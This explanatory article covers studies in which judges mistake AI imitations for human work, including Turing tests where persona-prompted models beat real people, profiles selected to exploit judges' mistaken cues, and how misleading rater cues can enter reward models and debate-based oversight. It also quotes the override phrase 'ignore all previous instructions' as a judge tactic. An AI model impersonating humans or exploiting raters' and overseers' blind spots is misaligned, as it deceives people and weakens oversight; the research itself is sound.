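# When human judges rate AI imitations as more authentic or correct than the real thing

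## What is being measured when judges prefer the imitation

In a Turing test published in a scientific journal in 2026, judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73% of rounds, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. A Turing test, based on a 1950 proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing, is a game in which a judge exchanges text messages with hidden partners and decides who is a person and who is a machine. Judges guessing at random would have picked the model about half the time, so these judges did worse than chance.

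Researchers have found similar results with photographs of faces, poems and online profiles, though not with every kind of material or AI system. In each experiment, researchers collect genuine items, such as poems by people or photographs of real people, and have an AI system imitate them. Then they show both to judges, often paid volunteers from an online panel, and ask for a decision. (Judges are called raters when a developer uses their decisions to train or rank AI models.) The results are often reported to the public as "people prefer AI", a phrase that covers several quite different measurements.

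### Origin, correctness and quality

Someone reading an answer to a medical question can judge who wrote it, whether it is right, or how good it is. Researchers can check the first judgement because they know where each item came from. They can check the second if someone competent has independently established the right answer. They have no such standard for quality, so they can't mark a reader wrong for finding an AI poem more moving than one by a famous poet.

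Suppose a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together. A busy doctor replies in one curt, accurate line. An AI system replies just as accurately, but also explains the reason and says what to watch for. Judges who prefer the AI answer are right to, because it is more useful to the patient. Now suppose the AI answer is just as clear and considerate but wrong about the drugs. Judges who accept it as correct have made an error, possibly a dangerous one, and the same clarity that made the first answer better helped persuade them. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accept as correct, and it can be high even among judges whose preferences are sensible.

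In practice the three questions overlap. When an experimenter asks "which answer do you prefer?", the judge rates quality, and correctness may count for a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the judge can check it. Judges can also confuse quality with origin. A judge who expects machines to write badly may think a poem was written by a human because it is enjoyable. So the interpretation of any of these results depends a good deal on how the question was worded, and if judges rate the AI's work higher on quality, that is not evidence that they failed at anything.

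### Right, at chance, or backwards

When there is an answer key, judges may tell real items from imitations and label them correctly, or they may be unable to tell them apart and label them no better than chance. They may also tell them apart but swap the labels, which is below-chance discrimination. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) used the term hyperrealism for their finding that judges called some AI-generated faces real more often than they did photographs of real people.

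A single percentage is often not enough to tell which of these has happened. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each participant talked for five minutes with one partner, either a person or a machine. Participants took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but they took actual humans for humans 67% of the time, so they were still more likely to suspect the machine than a person. If they had taken actual humans for humans only 45% of the time, the same 54% would have meant that the machine seemed human more often than real people did.

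The usual way to combine the two rates is a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first applied to tasks like hearing a faint tone in noise. For judgements of origin it is

$$d' = z(\text{share of human items that judges call human}) - z(\text{share of AI items that judges call human})$$

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, a share of 84% gives about 1, and a share of 16% gives about −1. The formula is based on a model in which each item gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression of humanness, and the judge says "human" whenever that impression passes a personal threshold. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that d′ is the distance between the average impressions made by the two kinds of item, measured in standard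 deviations. A lower threshold raises both shares, but subtracting one z value from the other cancels the effect.

In an invented example, judges see 100 human items and 100 AI items, one at a time, and call 45 of the human items and 60 of the AI items human. They are right about 45 human items and 40 AI items, or 42.5% of the total. Their d′ is z(0.45) minus z(0.60), or about −0.13 − 0.25 = −0.38. A d′ of zero would mean they could not tell the two kinds apart. For comparison, in a worked example from Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, an observer reports a signal on 47 of the 60 trials that contain one and on 21 of the 60 that do not, which gives a d′ of about 1.17. The shares of humans and GPT-4 judged human in Jones and Bergen's study give a d′ of roughly 0.34, which is positive but weak.

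Accuracy alone can hide a reversal. A much more trusting group of judges might call 90 of the human items and 95 of the AI items human. They would be right 47.5% of the time, which most readers would take for guessing. But their d′ would be about −0.36, nearly as far below zero as in the first example. Their accuracy is closer to 50% because they call almost everything human.

This separation assumes that the impressions follow bell curves with the same spread for both kinds of item. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers alone are not enough to check this. If the assumptions fail, d′ shifts with the judges' leanings. I would not rely on the second decimal place of any d′ in this literature. Most of the information is in its sign and whether that sign holds up in a new sample.

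A negative value means that judges did worse than chance. Stanislaw and Todorov mention sampling error and judges pressing the wrong button as possible causes. Sampling error is a concern in small studies. If every decision is independent, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 45% and 60% about 3% of the time with 100 items of each kind, and about a third of the time with 20.

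Waldmann and Göttert (1989) argue in *Response Bias in Below-Chance Performance* that true reversals are also plausible, at least outside the classic tone-in-noise experiments, when the wrong items look more familiar or more typical than the right ones. For example, an eyewitness may pick an innocent man out of a lineup because he fits the witness's idea of a criminal better than the culprit does. AI imitations may well cause the same mistake, because a system that learns the regularities of thousands of examples can easily produce something more typical than most real examples.

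### One item at a time, or two side by side

In the examples so far, judges see one item and say "human" or "AI". In other experiments, they see a genuine item next to an imitation and choose which is the human one, a design called two-alternative forced choice. A general tendency to say "human" has no effect here, because judges must choose exactly one of the two. They can still favour an item because of its position, and Landy notes that they often do, so careful experimenters vary which item comes first.

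Single-item and side-by-side designs give different percentages for the same underlying ability. A judge who compares two items compares two noisy impressions, and the noise in the difference is √2 times the noise in either one. The predicted share of correct side-by-side choices is therefore the proportion of a standard normal distribution that falls below d′/√2. For the invented judges with a d′ of −0.38, this is about 39%, compared with 42.5% for single items. The side-by-side design makes their reversal look worse, just as it makes good judges look better. The conversion assumes that seeing the items together does not change what judges look for, which is doubtful with long texts.

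A score of 50% therefore means different things in the two designs. GPT-4.5's 73% comes from a side-by-side choice, so judges chose the real people in only 27% of those rounds. GPT-4's 54% comes from single conversations and is hard to interpret without knowing how often judges rated the real people as human. The labels in published papers can mislead. Miller and colleagues call their task two-alternative forced choice, although their participants saw one face at a time.

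### Which cues lead judges astray

A d′ below zero does not explain why judges get the answer backwards. Researchers usually study that question with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for perception and others later extended to judgement in general. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge who cannot observe something directly, such as tomorrow's weather, and must infer it from cues visible today. For each cue, the analyst measures how strongly it is associated with the truth and with the judges' answers. A mismatch between the two shows where the judgement goes wrong.

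In an early application of the method in 1955, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to Rorschach inkblots. He compared each psychologist's estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test and found a median correlation of 0.47. He could then work out how strongly each feature was related to IQ and how much each psychologist had relied on it.

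Suppose half of the human texts and half of the AI texts mention the writer's family. Judges label 80% of the texts with a family mention as human, and 30% of the others. They rely heavily on this cue, but it is useless for telling the two kinds of text apart. They label 55% of the human texts and 55% of the AI texts as human, so their d′ is zero.

The other cue is typing errors, which the judges take as a sign of a human writer. Errors appear in 10 of the 100 human texts. They appear in 40 of the 100 AI texts because the model's persona prompt, which told it what character to play and how to write, asked for careless typing. Judges call 90% of the texts with errors human and 40% of those without. They therefore judge 45 of the human texts to be human (9 with errors and 36 without) and 60 of the AI texts (36 with errors and 24 without), the same totals as in the earlier example.

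Relying on a useless cue can reduce judges' accuracy to chance, but only a misleading cue can push it below chance. Below-chance discrimination therefore implies that the items differ in some way that judges can perceive. In the invented case, a judge who learned to treat typing errors as a sign of AI would do better than chance with the same texts.

Both kinds of cue occur in real data. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) found that judges of online profiles treated family topics as a sign of human writing, although these topics were not associated with either source. The judges also treated grammatical problems as a sign of AI, but the human-written profiles had more of them.

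Judges can also fail when they use sensible cues. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a meta-analysis that applied the lens model to decades of research on lie detection, found that people rarely look for the wrong signs, contrary to the standard explanation. The cues that people associate with lying overlap substantially with the cues that accompany it, but liars give off such weak signs that even a sensible judge does poorly. Better advice about cues would therefore help little with lie detection, but it could help more when judges mistake imitations for the real thing and the real thing for an imitation.

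Because cues tend to occur together, an analyst using this method may credit one cue with the influence of another. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that the weight of a single cue can be impossible to assess when judges combine cues in ways that are not additive. To establish that judges use a cue, researchers have to change it and see whether the judges' answers change.

### Where human judgement enters training and oversight

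Developers of AI systems also depend on human judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce what human raters prefer. The raters typically read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers usually want this judgement of quality to take accuracy into account, but raters can misjudge accuracy.

Human raters are too slow to score every answer a model produces during training. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer, and use its scores instead. The reward model learns from raters' past choices, so if those choices followed a misleading cue, it can learn to follow that cue too.

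Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they cannot fully check themselves, such as a very long computer program. A person still judges whether the work is correct, but the methods change the evidence that person has, for instance by adding another system's criticism of the work.

In debate, one form of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the side they think is correct. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it once an opponent points it out. But if the wrong side argues more persuasively, judges can pick it more than half the time.

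## Online profiles written by AI and by people

The best-documented case of judges relying on misleading cues comes from short online profiles. Jakesch and colleagues studied these using GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI language models that predate ChatGPT, so their numbers are out of date. Later studies still follow their method of comparing the cues judges look for with the actual differences between AI and human writing.

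The researchers chose three websites where strangers decide whether to trust each other: Airbnb for hosts, OkCupid for dating and Guru.com for freelance work. They collected tens of thousands of real profiles from each site and fine-tuned a model on them, meaning they continued its training on that one kind of text. GPT-2 wrote the Airbnb profiles and GPT-3 wrote the others. In the three main experiments, 4,000 people each read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them written by AI, and rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". The researchers counted the two most human ratings as "human" and the other three, including "not sure", as suspicion. Three smaller follow-up experiments brought the totals to 4,600 participants and 7,600 profiles.

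Judges were right about 52.2% of the Airbnb profiles, 51.4% of the dating profiles and 50.3% of the job profiles. Half of the dating judges could earn a $3 bonus, on top of a $1.40 fee, for getting at least 9 of 12 right, and they scored 51.6%. Half of the job judges learned after each rating whether they had been correct, and they scored 51.2%. They rated only twelve profiles, so this result is little evidence about the effect of longer training. In the supporting data from Jakesch and colleagues, people over 50 did slightly better than younger people (53% versus 51%), and technical knowledge made no difference.

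### Agreement without accuracy

The judges scored about 50%, as they would have by guessing, but they agreed with one another slightly more often than chance predicts. Jakesch and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, on a scale where 0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means complete agreement. The judges called 53.8% of profiles human, and two judges answering at random at that rate would agree about half the time. If the researchers calculated kappa on a two-way split between profiles judged human and profiles suspected of being AI-written, 0.07 corresponds to agreement about 54% of the time.

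That surplus is small, but over tens of thousands of judgements it is far too large to be luck. Nearly all of it must come from features that different judges read in the same way but that, on balance, did not point to the true source. Judges who recognised the source would also agree with each other, but the overall accuracy of 51.7% accounts for a kappa of only about 0.001.

The AI profiles contained clues to their source, so a lack of clues doesn't fully explain the judges' poor accuracy. The researchers asked 1,300 other people whether each profile was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, but not who wrote it. These people marked 13.6% of the AI profiles as nonsensical, against 9.6% of the human ones, and 12.7% against 7.1% as repetitive. A rule that labeled a profile as AI if at least one in three readers found it nonsensical or repetitive identified the source 58.8% of the time,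 which was more accurate than the judges' direct guesses.

### The cues one by one

The researchers then used the same profile features in two statistical models, one predicting whether a judge would suspect AI and the other whether AI had written the profile. The results are odds ratios, so a value of 1.10 means the feature raises the odds of the predicted outcome by 10%, and a value below 1 means it lowers them. A feature is a valid cue if both its odds ratios fall on the same side of 1, and a reversed cue if they fall on opposite sides.

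| Cue in the profile | Odds ratio for suspected AI | Odds ratio for actual AI | Kind of cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.105 | 1.233 | valid |
| Repetitive content | 1.083 | 1.470 | valid |
| Conversational words | 0.947 | 0.898 | valid |
| Grammatical problems | 1.048 | 0.851 | reversed |
| Rare word pairs | 1.042 | 0.666 | reversed |
| Long words | 1.034 | 0.783 | reversed |
| Contractions | 0.947 | 1.134 | reversed |
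| Family words | 0.910 | 1.014 (no clear link) | useless |
| First-person pronouns | 0.925 | 0.992 (no clear link) | useless |
| Length in words | 0.904 | 1.076 (no clear link) | useless |

A profile written by GPT-2 and quoted in the supporting data describes a host from Vermont who loves the snow that the family gets to ski on "during the summer". Judges were right to be suspicious of such nonsense, but it appeared mostly in GPT-2's profiles. The difference in nonsense was largest among the Airbnb profiles.

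Judges seem to have read these cues backwards because they made the intuitive assumption that a machine would make clumsy errors, choose odd word combinations and write stiffly, without contractions. A model trained to predict the next word tends to choose common sequences, which may be why unusual phrases were a sign of human writing.

Judges took family topics, first-person pronouns and greater length as signs of a human writer, but none of the three was informative. If the ratios are taken at face value, judges relied most on length, nonsense and family words, and of these only nonsense was informative. The two most informative features were rare word pairs, which judges took as a sign of the wrong kind of writer, and repetition, which they weighted less than family words.

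Judges probably disagreed about what grammar indicated, which the average doesn't show. Jakesch and colleagues sorted 800 of the judges' written explanations and found that 7% cited errors as a sign of AI and 5% as a sign of a human. A model using all the cues predicted individual verdicts with 57.6% accuracy, which leaves most of the judges' behaviour unexplained.

### Profiles selected to seem human

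If judges share mistaken cues, someone who knows the cues can exploit them. For the last three experiments, Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers on the earlier judges' verdicts to predict whether people would think a profile was human. They had GPT-2 and GPT-3 generate a large batch of new profiles, kept the fifth that the classifiers scored as most human-seeming, and showed a sample to new judges. (A reward model learns from raters' choices in much the same way.)

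The new judges called 65.7% of the selected profiles human, compared with 51.7% of the real ones and 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles. For selected job profiles, the figure was 71%. The overall figures give a d′ of about −0.36, a clear reversal. Ordinary output from the same models gave a d′ of about zero, and nobody had edited the text or improved the models, so the reversal came entirely from the selection.

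One of the selected job profiles describes a mother of three and grandmother of two from Iowa who loves to tell stories and make people laugh, but it includes almost nothing about her work. A real profile from the same site lists 19 years in journalism, the kinds of publication the writer has worked for and a current editing post. Judges had to decide only which writers were human, and they might have chosen differently if asked whom to hire.

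The classifiers' predictions held for new judges and new text, which confirms that the classifiers had learned real patterns in how people judge. The experiment can't show how much any single cue contributed, because the selected profiles differed from the others in many ways.

### What happens with newer models

Most later studies of everyday writing have found judges to be near chance or moderately accurate, rather than systematically wrong. Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) extended the earlier work most directly, in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*. They suspected the earlier comparison was unfair to people, who had written their profiles with no reason to prove they were human. So they asked people and GPT-4 to write advice to a friend in a troubled relationship. They told half the writers in each group that readers would try to spot the AI, and asked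 those writers to come across as human.

The one-sentence instruction raised GPT-4's average rating for humanness by 39% and the human writers' by under 3%. Kleinberg and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated human from AI texts by the chance that a randomly chosen human text was rated more human than a randomly chosen AI text, using the average of about three judges' ratings for each text. With the instruction, that chance fell from 83% to 62%. In a later experiment that added GPT-4o, it fell from 88% to 69%. Judges still rated the human texts as more human in every version.

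Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, tested a more common use of AI, polishing a person's draft. They took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Gemma 3 rewrite them. The 214 participants could tell the two kinds of post apart to some extent. They called 67% of the human posts human and only 43% of the altered ones, for a d′ of about 0.6. Their overall accuracy was 49%, but this doesn't mean they were guessing, because three quarters of the posts were AI-altered and "don't know" counted as a wrong answer. They did better than the participants in Jones and Bergen's Turing test did against GPT-4, though six original posts are a small sample for a general estimate.

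Telling the models not to sound like AI did not make their posts harder to spot. Participants spotted 44.6% of the posts written with that instruction and 41.1% of those written with the same prompt without it. This result differs from that of Kleinberg and colleagues, probably because these models were editing a human draft and had less room to change the voice, but the two studies also differ in models, genre and wording.

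Other recent results vary with the material:

- Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news texts by people and six language models and found no reliable discrimination, even for small models.
- The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes an experiment by Karakash and colleagues on personal statements for spine-surgery fellowships, a close relative of the job profile. The reviewers could not tell who had written them, but there were only eight reviewers.
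- In Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, people recognised short German chat messages by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 quite well. On the same scale as Kleinberg and colleagues' figures they reached 82%, although students had already told the models what still sounded artificial in some of the messages.
- Two raters in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) spotted AI-written survey answers fairly well, probably because the respondents who used AI had made little effort to hide it.

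### Which cues still hold

Some of the patterns in the 2023 table have since reversed, for different reasons. The pattern for contractions reversed because the models changed. GPT-3, fine-tuned on dating profiles, used more contractions than people did, but current chatbots write more formally. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that people skilled at detecting AI text now treat a lack of contractions and slang as a sign of AI. The old intuition that contractions suggest a human is now roughly correct.

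Judges seem to have changed how they interpret grammatical errors, which pointed to a human writer in 2023 and, according to the same skilled detectors, still do. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) who had to identify the source of online comments also relied on typos and uneven grammar, along with emotional language and a conversational tone. Repetition is still a sign of AI, at least when stock phrases are repeated. First-person pronouns did not help distinguish AI from human writing in 2023 but may do so now, since chatbots tend to use fewer of them than people do. Most of this evidence comes from the reasons readers gave, which is weaker than measuring how each cue relates to both readers' judgments and the actual source.

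It is less clear whether warmth makes writing seem human. Judges in 2023 associated warmth with people, but when Kleinberg and colleagues told GPT-4o to express three kinds of empathy, readers found the advice more empathetic and less human. By contrast, in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), human-seeming details and grammar misled people judging AI-written diabetes advice.

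People disagree about what AI writing looks like. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed students in Vermont and collected nearly 12,000 cases in which Wikipedia editors had flagged a page as AI-written. Over 90% of the students thought they could recognize AI writing at least sometimes, but they looked for contradictory signs, including both flowery and plain language, and both mistakes and the absence of mistakes. Students associated AI with a neutral, unemotional tone, while the editors associated it with an enthusiastic one. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often react to writing that doesn't suit its setting. They did not check whether the accusations were correct.

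The same cue can also suggest AI authorship in one setting and human authorship in another. Laubrock trained a language model on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. It became better at identifying AI-written newspaper and textbook passages, but it reversed the labels on the chat messages. People who learn to spot AI in news articles might make the same mistake.

### Writers who expect a detector

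People may write differently when they believe that readers or software are looking for AI. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with access to a Claude chatbot. Twelve of them saw a notice warning that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. Judges then read pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons.

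Tabach's test puts the odds of this happening by chance at about 1 in 4,000, but it assumes every choice is independent, and the choices concern only 41 texts. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked this person's two texts 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two texts, the figure falls to 52.1%. Even if all the remaining choices were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 7% of the time.

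Most writers in both groups had pasted in the chatbot's text nearly word for word, so most pairs had no right answer. Where a warned writer had written without the chatbot, the judges who picked that text were correct. The experiment therefore does not show judges rating AI text as more authentic than human writing. Tabach found no difference between the groups in pronouns, contractions, sentence length or the other features measured. The experiment weakly suggests that a warning leads a few people to do their own writing.

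Writers outside the laboratory are adapting too. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, recounts how the word "delve" became more than 15 times as common in scholarly databases between 2022 and 2024, then declined after readers started treating it as a sign of ChatGPT. Mezeklieva also had participants take turns editing news articles to make them seem more human, competing with a simulated AI that copied earlier participants' tricks. They kept finding new changes to make, but the texts' vocabulary became steadily less varied.

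### Would an AI accent help?

Jakesch and colleagues proposed that developers give AI a recognisable "accent" instead of making it imitate people so closely. An AI system could avoid the informal speech that readers associate with people, or use its own dialect, and still do its job. In Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), Hancock compared this to how listeners can effortlessly hear which part of England or the United States someone comes from. He suggested combining the accent with watermarking, a hidden statistical signal that software can detect.

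One argument for giving AI-written text an accent is that labels are weak. Users tend to ignore notices, and labeling every autocorrected message would be absurd. Readers also rarely wonder whether AI wrote a message. In two experiments at the University of Michigan with more than 1,300 people, most of those who read an AI-written message, such as an emailed apology, with no information about its source did not consider that AI might have written it.

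Jakesch and colleagues proposed giving AI a deliberate accent, partly because of the dangers of impersonation and fraud. Chatbots have since acquired something like an accent by accident, and the evidence from it is discouraging for the proposal. Mezeklieva cites evidence that words typical of ChatGPT have spread into people's unscripted speech. Readers in different communities also look for different signs of AI writing, and Kleinberg and colleagues made GPT-4 much harder to recognise with a short instruction. A deliberate accent could be more consistent than the accidental one, but it would last only where users had no reason to remove it, and people using AI for impersonation or fraud would have a reason.

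## Live chat and the Turing test

Unlike someone reading a profile, a Turing test judge can ask questions and press further when an answer seems odd. Judges at the first public contest of this kind still mistook programs for people and people for programs, even though questioning should make imitations easier to catch.

### The Shakespeare expert

The contest, for a prize founded by the businessman Hugh Loebner, took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Ten judges chatted with six programs and two people, each limited to a single topic. One of the people, Cynthia Clay, knew a great deal about Shakespeare, and some judges decided she was a computer. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, quotes one judge's reason: "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Shieber, a referee at the event, counts three judges who mistook Clay for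 a computer. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted two. Seibel (1992), who interviewed Clay, also counts two in *Turing Test, Etc*.

As a group, the judges ranked both people above all six programs on average, and they called a program human in only 8 of 60 conversations. Five of those eight errors involved a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation", so judges could take its non sequiturs for jokes. Shieber compares it to PARRY, an earlier program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, and the usual explanation is that irrelevant answers are typical of paranoid people. In both cases, judges could attribute the program's failings to its character. Researchers now give language models a character too, with a persona prompt.

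### Two conversations at once

The 73% result for GPT-4.5 comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which first appeared as a preprint in 2025. Each judge messaged a person and an AI system at the same time, in two panels of an ordinary-looking messaging app. After at most five minutes, the judges chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained their choice. The human partners, whom the researchers call witnesses, were other participants, and everyone played four rounds in each role.

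Jones and Bergen first ran the experiment with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, then repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The two groups played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages and 4.2 minutes per game. The software delayed each AI reply based on the length of the messages, because an instant answer would have revealed that it came from a machine.

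The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts each. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. It also supplied recent news and details that real participants would know, such as the current psychology courses. The persona prompt also told the model to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's words back into questions, and GPT-4o with the minimal prompt.

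The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the AI system as the human.

| AI witness | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

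Only GPT-4.5 with the persona beat real people in both groups. Judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, which for a side-by-side choice corresponds to a d′ of about −0.86. That is more than twice as far below zero as the d′ for the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues selected to seem human. With the minimal prompt, the same model gives a d′ of about +0.5, so a few lines about a shy young person were enough to change judges from moderately accurate to usually wrong.

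LLaMa's overall figure combines two different results. Online participants picked it over the real person well above half the time, while students did so 45% of the time, which was not reliably different from guessing. The students were better at identifying the human against every system, possibly because both humans in a game attended the same university and could ask each other about campus slang or where to get lunch. Even so, most of them chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

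Judges picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time. Some may simply have been gullible, but many explained that it was sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. They expected an AI to behave like the polite assistants of the 2020s, and ELIZA is a crude program from the 1960s. GPT-4o without a persona matched that expectation, and judges picked it no more often than ELIZA.

### What judges asked, and what worked

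Judges made small talk about the witness's day, job or personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic.

Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that a model's training data are full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so a model can easily answer such questions convincingly. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). Few judges tried either. It isn't clear that these tactics caused the better results, because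 the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway.

The reasons judges gave show a similar mismatch. They most often cited linguistic style (27%), such as a typing error or a "humanly" turn of phrase, and then the flow of the conversation (23%). Many cited only a feeling. Judges were most accurate when they cited how directly a witness dealt with questions, or something the witness didn't know. The judge who suspected Cynthia Clay had also gone by knowledge, treating a great deal of it as the mark of a machine. Ignorance is a reasonable sign of a person when the machine hasn't been told to hide its knowledge. But these averages cover games against all the AI systems, and the cue may be much less useful against a model playing a character. Bergen told UC San Diego that the successful models were winning by making mistakes like a human would.

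Jones and Bergen explain the reversal by arguing that judges can't observe humanness, so they compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and machines behave. A model can then beat a real person by seeming more like the judge's idea of a person or less like the judge's idea of a machine. The persona prompt did both, because judges expected machines to be formal and well informed. If this is right, the results should shift as people's expectations of chatbots change, and a prompt that worked in 2025 could later help judges identify the model.

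### Reading a conversation instead of holding it

Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether it matters if the judge asks the questions. They started from 616 games in which a student chatted for up to five minutes with one witness, either a person or an AI system. Then 50 other students from the same pool each read 50 of the transcripts and gave their own verdicts. The AI witnesses were ELIZA and GPT-4o, the latter with nine prompts. One prompt, called TikTok, had the model write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes.

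The readers called the TikTok witness human 84% of the time and real people human 73% of the time, for a d′ of about −0.4. So the reversal doesn't depend on the side-by-side design or on GPT-4.5. It did depend on the prompt, since readers called GPT-4o human 64% of the time when it played a sarcastic, moody character and 30% of the time with a minimal prompt. They recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, so they were not simply careless.

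The students who held the conversations were right only slightly more often than the readers (64% against 60%), and the difference could be due to chance. This is also relevant to debate, where a judge may only read what the two sides wrote. An earlier version of the study found a gap of 16 points, but its readers and questioners came from different populations. Readers also agreed far more than the judges of online profiles had, with a kappa of 0.54 against 0.07. Some of that agreement came from easy cases like ELIZA, but on the TikTok witness most readers agreed on the wrong answer.

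Rathi and colleagues also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o. It was right only 49% of the time, significantly worse than either group of students, and it called the TikTok witness human 95% of the time. It called 92% of the real people and 75% of the AI witnesses human, and this bias lowered its score because nearly two thirds of the transcripts came from AI witnesses. Its d′ works out at about 0.73, compared with about 0.69 for the student readers. These figures are rough because they pool easy and hard witnesses, but they suggest that GPT-4o separated people from machines about as well as the students did and was much more inclined to say "human".

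Later models do better as judges. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games and asked which conversation in each pair involved two humans. The original judges had been right in 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the wording, in 89%.

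The persona prompt hurt the language models as well as the people:

| Judge | AI witness without persona | AI witness with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

GPTZero's accuracy stayed stable, so the conversations still contained clues to who was human, even when people were picking the wrong partner. It did poorly on ELIZA, catching it only 59% of the time, presumably because ELIZA's canned sentences look nothing like a language model's output. Both language models caught ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues caution that the best judges are newer than the systems they were judging and may have been trained on those systems' output. A detector that fails on an unfamiliar kind of machine would also be a risky replacement for human judges.

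### Was the prompt a trick?

Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt by piloting five prompts with seven models and keeping the combinations that did best. A pilot usually overstates how good its winner is, but they then measured the prompt's success in new games with new participants, so the 73% is a fair estimate for that prompt. It is weak evidence of how human GPT-4.5 seemed in ordinary use, when nobody had asked it to impersonate anyone. A fraudster would also try several prompts, so the selected prompt is the right one to test when judging the risk of fraud.

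Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, criticise personas for a different reason. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 study, the prompt described GPT-4's character as young, sassy, bad at maths and not very knowledgeable. Temtsin and colleagues compare this with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose developers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Organisers announced in 2014 that Goostman had passed the Turing test, but judges may have made allowances for a child writing in a foreign language, much as the 1991 judges did for whimsy.

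Jones and Bergen reply that in the three-party game judges compare the model with a real person, so to do better than 50% it has to seem more human than that person, not merely plausible. This answers the worry about lenient judges, but it doesn't rule out superficial tricks. If judges take slang as a sign of a person, and the real person writes in plain sentences, the model can win on slang alone. Jones and Bergen partly concede this when they suggest that people might have matched the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old, though they did not test this.

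They also didn't pay anyone extra for success. A student earning course credit has little reason to work hard at seeming human, and a bored witness who types "idk" may well lose to a model that keeps the conversation going. Better motivation might not change much, though. Kleinberg and colleagues told human writers to come across as human, which hardly helped them, and a bonus for accuracy didn't improve the performance of people judging online profiles. Neither result comes from live chat, where people could put in effort in more ways. A better test would give the human witnesses the same character and pay them for convincing the judge.

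### Was five minutes too short?

Turing mentioned five minutes in a prediction about computers around 2000, and scholars disagree about whether he meant it as a rule of the game. To see whether the time limit mattered, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 online participants and games that lasted 15 minutes. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

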